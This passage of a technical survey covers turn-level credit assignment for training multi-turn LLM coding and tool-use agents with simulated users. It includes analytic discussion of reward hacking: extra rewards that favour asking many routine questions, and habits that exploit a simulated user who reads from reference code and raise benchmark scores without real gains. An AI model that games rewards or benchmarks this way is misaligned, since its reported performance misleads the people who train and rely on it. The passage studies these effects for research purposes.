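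Deng and colleagues had less success with a general judgment of quality, in which a language model ranked questions for quality and relevance to produce the reward. The model's prompt contained the dialogue but not the user's goal. The resulting questions lowered the agent's success rate from 15.4% to 13.2%. The difference is small and the tasks differed, but CLARITI's judge had an easier job because it answered narrow questions and had access to the full issue. The judge used hidden requirements much as SWEET-RL's critic does, except that the researchers wrote its scoring rules in advance.

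### Which added rewards preserve the best policy?

A reward for good questions can speed up learning but also change which agent scores best. Suppose the three-turn conversation could run longer and each answered question added 0.1 to the reward. An agent that asks about duplicates and then writes the code would average 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that asks nine routine questions and then guesses would average 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Training would favor the second agent, although its code passes the test half as often.

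Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids this. It starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea without a discount: if the agent returns to a state it has already visited, the added rewards along the way must sum to zero, so going in circles earns nothing.

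Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, so if Φ is zero at the end of the conversation, the added rewards always sum to −Φ(start). The agent cannot change this sum, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some problems, unless the trainer knows more about the problem.

The value of a conversation history can serve as its potential. Each turn's reward is then the change in value that a turn-level critic estimates, such as +0.2 for the question about duplicates.

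The potential Φ can also measure information about a known goal, using the log-probability that a frozen model assigns to that goal. *CIGPO* rewards each reading step with the change in a quantity of this kind. But it doesn't subtract the accumulated information at the end, so the agent still earns more reward by collecting more information, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Subtracting it would remove much of the benefit. If training credits each turn with all the rewards that follow, the added rewards cancel and leave *R* − Φ(*h*ₜ). Φ is then only a baseline, so on average a good question gets no extra credit in a conversation that was bound to fail. InfoPO can reward such a question only because its added reward is not of this kind. The same is true of FACA, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

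InfoPO's gate limits the resulting distortion but does not remove it. The gate depends only on how much outcomes differ, so the weight on information gain returns to its maximum when all five conversations pass. On a task the agent has mastered, training therefore keeps rewarding replies that change its next message, even though its test results cannot improve.

In Kong and colleagues' training curves for ColBench, the number of turns rose only temporarily, so the agent did not keep asking more and more questions. They found that performance was stable with β between 0.1 and 0.5, but at 2.0 the agent sought too much feedback and performed significantly worse.

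## Do the results hold with a different user?

A question is worth what the user's reply makes possible, so its advantage depends on who replies. Suppose the user in the three-turn example gives a useful answer about duplicates only half the time and otherwise says "I don't know". The value after asking falls from 0.8 to

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6,

and the starting value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The advantage of asking drops from +0.2 to +0.1, although the agent asks exactly the same question. If the user answers usefully with probability *q*, the advantage is 0.2*q*.

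A vaguer user also makes trajectory-level credit noisier. The difference in pass rates between conversations with and without the question is half as large, so it takes 48 conversations of each kind, instead of 10, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Suppose the user ignores the agent's first question about duplicates but answers if the agent repeats it in turn 2. An agent that repeats the question passes 80% of the time, while one that moves on passes 40% of the time, the same as if it had never asked. If the user in training always answers at once, the agent never has a question ignored, so it can't learn to repeat one, even with perfect turn-level credit.

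### What ColBench's simulated user knows

ColBench prompts the simulator to behave like a human who needs help, but limits it to two-sentence replies based on the reference code. The simulated user therefore has exactly the information in that code.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* includes an example of how oddly a simulated user can behave. The user wants a function that describes the weather from a temperature and a wind speed, using words like "breezy" and "muggy". GPT-5.4 asked about the units and whether there were fixed thresholds. The simulated user didn't know the units but gave a list of phrases with exact cut-offs, such as "cold and gentle" for a wind speed under 5 and a temperature under 15. GPT-5.4 got the remaining rules by asking one follow-up question, and the code passed. A real person would probably know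 whether they meant Celsius or Fahrenheit, but would be unlikely to have six phrases and their cut-offs ready.

An agent trained with this user could learn to ask for a complete list of conditions and return values, which works well when the user is reading from a program. It could also learn that "I don't know" means the detail is absent from the reference code and can't affect the tests. A real person who says this may not have decided yet and may object when they see the result. Both habits would raise the success rate on ColBench's test tasks, where the user has the same knowledge, so we can't detect them from that rate.

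### More helpful and less helpful users

Kong and colleagues trained their InfoPO agents with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then changed the user when testing the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent. Their score for ColBench averages the share of unit tests passed and the share of tasks solved:

| Simulated user at test time | ColBench average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 0.480 |
| GPT-4o-mini, more helpful prompt | 0.483 |
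| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 0.502 |

The more helpful prompt asks for complete answers of up to four sentences, encourages the user to volunteer relevant information, and drops the rule about saying "I don't know". This prompt made almost no difference. The gain with GPT-4.1 is about one standard error if we treat the runs as independent.

The agent therefore doesn't seem to depend on the behavior of one particular user model. But both changes made the user more helpful or more capable, so they don't show how the agent would perform with a worse one. Kong and colleagues also report no baselines with the new users, so it's unclear whether InfoPO would still outperform trajectory-level credit.

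The October 2026 persona study looked for worse users. Its method, TIPER, starts from ColBench's default user and adds a persona, which is instructions about how to behave. GPT-5.5 reads recent conversations and rewrites the persona to make the agent fail more often. The user may be vague or leave things out, but may not invent facts and must eventually answer a direct question about something in the reference code. Two other models check the conversations and discard any in which the user broke these rules.

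The researchers ran a separate search for each of the seven agents and tested the chosen persona on the same 50 tasks as the default user. All seven agents did worse than with the default user. The success rates are again per attempt:

| Agent | Unit tests passed | Change from default user | Success rate | Change from default user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 72.8% | −3.8 | 27.3% | −9.3 |
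| MUSE-Glimmer | 60.6% | −18.2 | 27.3% | −18.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.6% | −18.6 | 16.0% | −19.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 50.0% | −27.8 | 16.7% | −22.7 |
| DS-V4-Flash | 40.0% | −27.6 | 13.3% | −16.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.2% | −7.6 | 12.7% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2% | −17.4 | 6.7% | −15.3 |

The 95% intervals for MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus are consistent with no change in the share of unit tests passed. Each agent faced a different persona, so the table does not reliably show which agent is best with difficult users.

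In the weather task, the persona made the user answer only the first part of a multi-part question. GPT-5.4 asked about units, thresholds and phrasing style all at once. The user said the units weren't specified and that a simple phrase would do. GPT-5.4 then made up its own thresholds, and its code returned "freezing with a light breeze" where the test expected "cold and gentle". With this persona, the user would have answered the question about thresholds if GPT-5.4 had repeated it.

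Human reviewers judged 29 of 30 GPT-5.4 failures on ColBench fair to the agent and traced 28 to a specific mistake it made, so most of these failures were avoidable. But the search looks for users who cause failure, so its results don't show how agents would do with typical users. The study also tested only prompted agents with no training on ColBench, so it doesn't show whether SWEET-RL or InfoPO would make an agent more robust.

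The effect also depends on which model plays the persona. On phone-support tasks, a persona developed with GPT-5.4 as the user lowered the agent's score by 25 points. When DS-V4-Flash or Claude-Sonnet-5 played the same persona, the score fell by only 4 to 5 points.

### When parts of the reply go missing

Bao and colleagues tested whether training with a less informative user would fix the problem. They used two sets of tool-use dialogues, the retail tasks of τ²-bench and the booking tasks of ToolWOZ, and replaced random sentences in the user's replies with the marker "[inaudible]". The simulated user still saw its complete replies, so it behaved like someone who believes they have been clear.

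They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO under different rates of loss and tested each version with complete replies and with 40% of sentences missing:

| User in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, 40% missing | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
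| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

When sentences were missing from replies, the agent trained with complete replies scored 12.7 points lower on τ²-bench and 10.9 points lower on ToolWOZ. Training with missing sentences didn't reliably reduce this drop. The best ToolWOZ result with 40% of sentences missing was 77.1%, only 2.5 points above the agent trained with complete replies, while three runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. Varying the share of missing sentences during training, or raising it gradually, didn't reliably help either.

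Asking more often did not solve the problem. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but success changed by less than 2 points. Bao and colleagues then returned to 150 places in ToolWOZ dialogues where the agent seemed to have lost a detail it needed. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat the reply there recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases whose labels held up when they checked them. Asking after every missing sentence recovered only 12%.

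An agent therefore has to recognise which missing detail matters, and this is the kind of distinction that turn-level credit is meant to teach. Bao and colleagues' own method, STAGPO, compares turns that reached similar situations. They trained the smaller Qwen3.5-2B with complete ToolWOZ replies using STAGPO, InfoPO and GRPO, then tested all three agents with missing sentences:

| Method, trained with complete replies | Complete replies | 40% missing | Loss |
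|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.9% | 63.7% | 11.2 |
| STAGPO | 82.3% | 72.9% | 9.4 |
| InfoPO | 85.3% | 74.8% | 10.5 |

Both turn-level methods kept their lead with the less informative user, but their performance dropped almost as much as GRPO's. They produced better agents overall, but those agents were not much more robust to a change of user.

Even the lead is uncertain, because this GRPO agent came from an earlier experiment with different training settings. When Bao and colleagues trained and tested GRPO with 40% of sentences missing, it scored 62.1% under the earlier settings and 72.0% under the settings they used for STAGPO. A difference of that size could account for most of the lead in the table.

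### Do agents trained with simulated users help real people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly, though not on coding. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model prompted to play a user, as in ColBench. Another was fine-tuned from the same base model on messages that real people sent to chatbots. Other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

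The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. For at least five turns, participants compared two assistants' replies side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

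Testing with the simulator used in training would have hidden this difference. These are the judges' scores, out of 100, with each simulator:

| Assistant | Tested with the role-playing user | Tested with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play keeps only 12 of its 20 points of improvement, while the other keeps all of its own. SWEET-RL's main result might also shrink with a different user, since the same model played the user in training and in the test.

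Using a stronger model to role-play the user may not help. Suh and colleagues found no significant gain on WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users, when they switched the role-playing simulator to newer and larger models. Larger models presumably write more fluently, but fluent messages aren't necessarily typical of real users. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, did improve the assistant.

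These results may not carry over fully to ColBench, because unit tests are stricter than a language model judge and success is more clearly defined for a program than for a blog post. On WildBench's coding tasks, the two training methods did not differ significantly. But WildBench provides the conversation up to the last user message and tests only the next reply, so it can't show whether an assistant asks useful questions or how it handles the answers.

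Neither of the two main ColBench training papers reports tests with human users. Zhou and colleagues tested SWEET-RL with simulated users, and Kong and colleagues state that all their experiments took place in simulated environments. Suh and colleagues chose writing for their study partly because most people can do it without special skills. A similar study of ColBench would need participants who can say what they want from a Python function. It would also need a new definition of success, because a person who hasn't read the reference code may reasonably want something that ColBench's tests reject.

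### Repositories and whole programs

Two newer benchmarks also use tests to score conversations, but on larger software, and both check their simulated users more carefully than ColBench does. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) adapts SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing code repositories. The agent starts with a short request that leaves out important details. It can then inspect and edit the repository, run commands and send messages to the user. The repository's tests determine whether it has solved the problem.

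The simulated user, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, is given the full text of the original problem report but not the solution or the tests, so unlike ColBench's user, it can't read out the logic of a finished program. Before each reply reaches the agent, the same model checks it for invented facts and other errors, such as claiming to have run new code, and rewrites it if necessary. However, a model checking its own replies may repeat its mistakes. King and Flanigan reviewed all the opening requests by hand and found that 13% needed changes.

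Asking questions helps at this scale too. With GPT-5-mini, a standard coding agent solved 34.3% of the problems. An agent told to resolve ambiguities with the user solved 54.2%, and one that also kept a list of known and unknown details solved 58.8%. All three had the same tools, so the gain came from their instructions.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves from repairing existing code to writing whole programs. Its 100 tasks come from jobs that paid at least $4,000 each on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent questions a simulated client who knows the complete requirements, then builds the software without further help. A supervisor model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and the client must revise any that fall short. GPT-5.6 Luna plays both client and supervisor, so the supervisor may miss some of the client's mistakes.

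A check like this could have caught the simulator's misleading reply about `demographic_stats` in the `recognize_tribe` task. Checking makes the test fairer to the agent, but it also makes the client more reliable than many real clients. An agent trained with such a client would get little practice at noticing contradictions or forgotten details.

SWE-Clar also separately measures what the agent has understood. After the conversation with the client ends, one copy of the agent writes the program while another answers questions about the requirements, with 512 questions across the 100 tasks. Both copies can see the conversation but not each other's work. GPT-6 Astra had the best results of nine models. It scored 87.5% on the questions, and 67% of its programs passed every test.

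Li and colleagues use these scores only for evaluation, but a trainer could use the understanding score as a reward for the questioning stage. In the three-turn example, an agent that asked about duplicates and then wrote a bug would still get credit for knowing what the user wanted. The trainer would need a written list of requirements for every task. On ColBench, a model could draft each list from the reference code.

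## When is turn-level credit worth its cost?

Turn-level credit needs extra models, data or computation, and its main benefit is a less noisy training signal. How much noise it can remove depends on the task. Pernot and Retault attribute much of the noise to routine turns, such as the middle turn of the three-turn example, and call all other turns critical. Decision density, written ρ, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. In the example, the opening message and the code are critical, so ρ is 2/3.

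A turn is routine only if every message leads to the same distribution of final rewards. The same average is not enough, because GRPO's scores are not proportional to the rewards, so two messages with the same average reward can get different average scores. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution.

### Why routine turns add only noise

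With trajectory-level credit, every message the agent could send in a routine turn gets the same score on average, so the turn's contributions to the update cancel out over many conversations but add noise in a single one. With a perfect critic, every routine message has an advantage of exactly zero, so routine turns contribute nothing to the update.

Now suppose the number of critical turns, *C*, stays fixed while the conversation gains routine turns. The average update stays about the same size under both methods. With a perfect critic, its variance doesn't grow either. With trajectory-level credit, each routine turn adds a similar amount of variance, so the total grows in proportion to the number of turns, *T*. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average update divided by its standard deviation. Since *T* = *C*/ρ,

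(turn-level ratio) / (trajectory-level ratio) ∝ √*T* ∝ 1/√ρ.

Averaging over N conversations divides the noise by √N, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio is equivalent to averaging over four times as many conversations.

The formula shows how the advantage of turn-level credit grows as density falls, but it doesn't say that the two methods are equal when every turn is critical. The three-turn example makes this clear. Suppose each turn has one parameter, which sets the log-odds of its two options, and that the middle turn has two equally likely messages. The variances of the updates are:

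| Turn | Exact advantages | Same credit for every turn (*R* − 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: asks or does not ask | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2: routine message | 0 | 0.060 |
| 3: bug-free or buggy code | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.038 | 0.148 |

Exact advantages improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(0.148/0.038), or about 2.0. Without the routine turn, the factor would still be about 1.5, because exact credit also keeps a bug in turn 3 from affecting the credit for the question in turn 1.

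### What the result assumes

Pernot and Retault assume that adding routine turns doesn't change the critical decisions, and that the agent keeps varying its messages in them. If the agent nearly always sends the same routine message, those turns add little noise, so turn-level credit has less to remove. It also has less to remove when all the conversations in a GRPO group have the same outcome, because every score is then zero. Real turns are rarely exactly routine. For these reasons, Pernot and Retault describe 1/√ρ as an upper limit on how the gap can grow.

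The result also needs a good critic. If the critic's errors average out to zero and add variance σ² per turn, the advantage of turn-level credit scales as

1/√(ρ + σ²).

With a density ρ of 0.3 and no critic errors, the formula gives 1.8. If σ² is also 0.3, it gives 1.3. When σ² is much larger than ρ, a lower density hardly helps, because the critic's errors add noise back to the routine turns. The formula leaves out systematic errors, which can push training in the wrong direction no matter how many conversations the trainer collects.

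### Two experiments with doors

Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in a small artificial environment called Diluted Doors. The agent, a transformer with about 30,000 parameters, must pick the correct door out of four, four times. *L* routine steps with four equivalent paths follow each choice. The reward at the end is the fraction of correct choices. The density is 1/(1 + *L*), and the researchers varied *L* from 0 to 50.

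The first experiment measured signal-to-noise ratios before training, using exact values instead of a critic's estimates. Turn-level credit had 2.30 times the ratio of trajectory-level credit when every turn was critical, and 17.41 times when only one in 51 was. A fitted power law had an exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5.

The factor of 2.30 has the same cause as the 1.5 in the three-turn example, since equal credit makes the score for one door depend on luck with the other three. In a simplified version where each turn has its own parameters, the factor is √(5.5 + 6*L*), which gives 2.3 for *L* = 0 and 17.5 for *L* = 50, almost exactly the measured values.

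The second experiment trained agents until their average reward reached 0.9. When every turn was critical, both methods needed about 77 training steps. At the lowest density of critical turns, trajectory-level credit needed about 225 steps and turn-level credit needed 102. Turn-level credit's 17-to-1 advantage in signal-to-noise ratio thus yielded only about a 2-to-1 advantage in training steps.

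The critic probably explains part of the difference. This time the researchers estimated each value from eight continuations, so routine turns got small random credits instead of zero. In the simplified version, this noise alone limits the advantage in signal-to-noise ratio to about 3 at any density.

Counting training steps also leaves out the compute used for the estimates. An episode at the lowest density has 204 turns, so eight continuations from each turn add 1,632 simulations to every episode. Pernot and Retault chose this method because it let them control the critic's accuracy. A learned critic would use much less compute, but they did not test one. They also ran no experiments with language-model agents.

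### How much dilution is there on ColBench?

No one has measured ColBench's decision density, the fraction of turns that are critical. If three turns in ten are critical, the scaling factor is √(10/3), or about 1.8, which is equivalent to having about 3.3 times as many conversations. If every turn is critical, the factor is 1 and turn-level credit has no dilution to remove.

ColBench is probably closer to the second case. Its conversations have at most ten rounds, and the three agents that worked on `recognize_tribe` sent three to five messages each. Every message either asked about the requirements or submitted code. If one message in five were routine, the factor would be only 1.1.

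A turn can be critical even when the user can't answer the agent's question, if the agent could have asked something more useful at that point. Replays from the same history could measure the density of critical turns, but the result would apply only to that agent, because whether a turn is critical depends on the messages the agent is likely to send.

If ColBench has few routine turns, removing their noise can't explain much of SWEET-RL's 6-point lead over multi-turn DPO. That explanation is also less likely because the lead disappeared when the reference code was removed from the critic's input, even though the routine turns hadn't changed. And SWEET-RL doesn't give routine turns zero credit, since it ranks the candidate messages there too. The lead more likely comes from distinguishing good messages from bad ones in the critical turns, where the reference code helps.

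Dilution should matter more when an agent works alone for a long time. Zhang cites a SWE-bench set-up in which agents took about 64 turns per software problem. If eight of those turns were critical, the factor would be √8, or about 2.8. *TRACE* (2026), which assigns credit to the tool calls of search agents, identifies one decisive call in each of ten searches. In the five failures, the agent had already found the answer and lost it after a single call. These examples show how much turns can differ in importance, but ten chosen cases can't establish what share of turns is typically critical.

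### The case for trajectory-level credit

A score for a whole conversation mixes the effect of one turn with everything before and after it. The effects of the other turns cancel in the average update, which is what matters for training. *RTPO* (2026) concludes that the score is not a valid measure of a turn, since conversations about the same task may reach quite different situations by then, but this is true only of a single conversation.

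Trajectory-level credit gets this average right without anyone having to define a good question. If an unusual question helps the agent in a way no critic would recognize, conversations that contain it pass more often, and training makes the question more likely. The agent can still exploit weak tests or an unrealistic simulated user, but there is no critic or reward for good questions to exploit. The trainer can also run more conversations with the computation a critic would have used.

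When most turns are critical, equal credit may be the better choice. In the door experiment, exact turn-level credit had a better signal-to-noise ratio than equal credit even when every turn was critical, but turn-level credit computed from estimated values saved no training steps. Equal credit did best in Qian and colleagues' comparison of rules for dividing rewards among turns.

Zhang finds no paper that systematically compares many conversations with crude credit against fewer conversations with precise credit for the same amount of computation, but expects precise credit to become more worthwhile as conversations get longer. Pernot and Retault's analysis suggests that this holds only if the added turns are routine. If every question in a long conversation matters, its length is not a reason to use a critic.

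### A turn-level reward that lowered the score

In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to call software tools in an environment simulated entirely by an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model generates the tasks, acts as the user and the tools, and judges each finished conversation. Whenever it replies as the user or a tool, it also rates the agent's last message as 1 (clear progress), 0 (little progress) or −1 (wrong or confusing).

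The standard version of the method ignores these ratings and uses GRPO with the final judgment. In a side experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced GRPO's score with a credit for each turn, computed from its rating *r*:

credit = (*r* + 1)/2 if *r* is 0 or 1, and (*r* − 1)/2 if *r* is −1.

The score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, fell from 35.62 to 33.00. The untrained model scored 32.12. Of the two single-turn scores, one rose slightly and the other fell slightly.

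The drop could be due to chance, because the 95% interval around 35.62 runs from 32.38 to 39.00. Tang and colleagues also call the formula naïve and note that the credits may not average to zero. A message that makes little progress gets +0.5, so training makes mediocre messages more likely as well as good ones. These effects cancel on average, as with any constant added to the credit, but they add noise.

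The formula also omits the final judgment, so the agent no longer learns from whether it completed the task. Each turn's credit depends only on its own rating, so a message gets no credit for improving later turns. The experiment therefore compares two different rewards and provides little evidence about how best to divide one final reward among the turns.

### ToolVerse and its reference traces

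In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) had better information about each turn. They built 422 software environments with about 4,400 tools and generated tasks, each with a reference trace listing the tool calls required at every turn. A turn earns 1 if the agent makes all the required calls with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise.

Their method compares each turn's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same turn. It then adds half of a second comparison, based on the rewards the agent earns in later turns. A gate sets these later rewards to zero if the agent got the current turn wrong. The scores with GRPO and with this method were:

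| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.50 → 28.25 | 25.77 → 26.83 | 48.34 → 55.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.25 → 37.50 | 30.10 → 32.37 | 56.66 → 61.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 22.50 → 24.12 | 30.17 → 32.40 | 50.84 → 61.66 |

The turn-level method scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons. Outside ACEBench-Agent, its lead was mostly 1 to 2 points. All three benchmarks test tool use. The scores are averages over four test runs, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

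An experiment with Qwen3-8B helps to explain Tang and colleagues' result. When each turn got credit only for its own reward, the agent scored below GRPO on both BFCL (33.75) and τ²-bench (27.33). Adding credit for later rewards, without the gate that withholds it from turns the agent got wrong, gave 35.00 and 28.17, still below GRPO. The method beat GRPO only when it used both later rewards and the gate, so even accurate rewards for single turns were not enough on their own.

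*ToolVerse* also offers a proof that the method reduces variance. The proof relies on multiplying later rewards by a number below 1. This reduces their variance, but it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

A reference trace suits a task with a known sequence of tool calls. It would be hard to write one for a clarifying conversation, because an agent can ask about duplicates and sorting in either order or in one question. If the trace listed one order, the method would penalize the other, even if the code passed. ColBench supplies reference code but no reference conversation, so a critic has to infer which questions lead to that code.

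### Comparing methods at equal cost

Suppose turn-level credit makes each conversation *c* times as expensive and improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the update by a factor of *r*. Spending the same money on trajectory-level credit would buy *c* times as many conversations and improve the ratio by a factor of √*c*. Turn-level credit gives the less noisy update only if *r*² is greater than *c*.

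InfoPO increased training time by a factor of 1.63 on average in Kong and colleagues' experiments, so by this rule it would need an *r* of at least 1.28. The rule fits InfoPO only loosely, because InfoPO adds a new reward as well as dividing the existing one. If time is proportional to the number of conversations, GRPO could use the extra time to sample eight per task instead of five. For a task with a pass rate of 14%, this would lower the chance that all the conversations have the same outcome from 47% to 30%. InfoPO led on ColBench, but the baselines in that comparison did not get this extra time.

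Few papers settle such questions. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report:

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a trajectory-level method | 40 |
| A test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| Only some of these matched | 21 |
| Extra cost of the credit method as a number | 21 |
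| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

In nearly all of the 42 papers, the proposed method beat a simpler one, but fewer than half fully matched the conditions for the two methods, and fewer than a quarter repeated the training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated it, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. The papers are not a random sample, and some may have matched their budgets without saying so. But many gains in this field are only a few points, and a different random seed or a larger budget for the baseline could change a score by that much.

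### Which method suits which task?

The methods differ most in what they need besides the final test:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, leave-one-out | Several conversations per task | Cheap simulated users, mixed outcomes, few routine turns |
| SWEET-RL | Reference code, a separate critic, 16 candidate messages per turn | Recorded conversations about tasks with known solutions |
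| Turn-PPO | A critic trained alongside the agent | Long tasks with many routine turns |
| Replays, as in VinePPO | A restorable user and many continuations | Cheap simulators, or checks on another method's scores |
| STAGPO | Written notes and a hand-designed key | Many tasks that require the same few details |
| InfoPO | Informative replies and about 1.6 times the training time | Groups in which every conversation fails |
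| FACA | A simulated user that labels its reactions | Users who can see whether each step worked |
| ToolVerse | Correct tool calls for every turn | Fixed procedures |

For a ColBench-like task with a simulator that takes little compute, trajectory-level credit is a sensible starting point. If every attempt fails in many groups, the trainer can first try larger groups or a reward for the fraction of tests passed. If these don't help, InfoPO's extra signal is more worth adding, provided the simulated user doesn't give detailed answers to vague questions.

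When reference code exists, a cautious way to use it is to show it to a critic and use the critic's predictions as a privileged baseline. A poor prediction then adds noise but doesn't bias the average update. Replacing the test result with the critic's score can remove more noise, but the agent then also learns the critic's mistakes.

When real people play the user, each conversation takes up someone's time, so the added work of training a critic may be small by comparison. But the conversations can't be replayed, and most real requests come without reference code. The main option is then a critic that reads only the conversation. On ColBench, SWEET-RL without the reference code did no better than multi-turn DPO.
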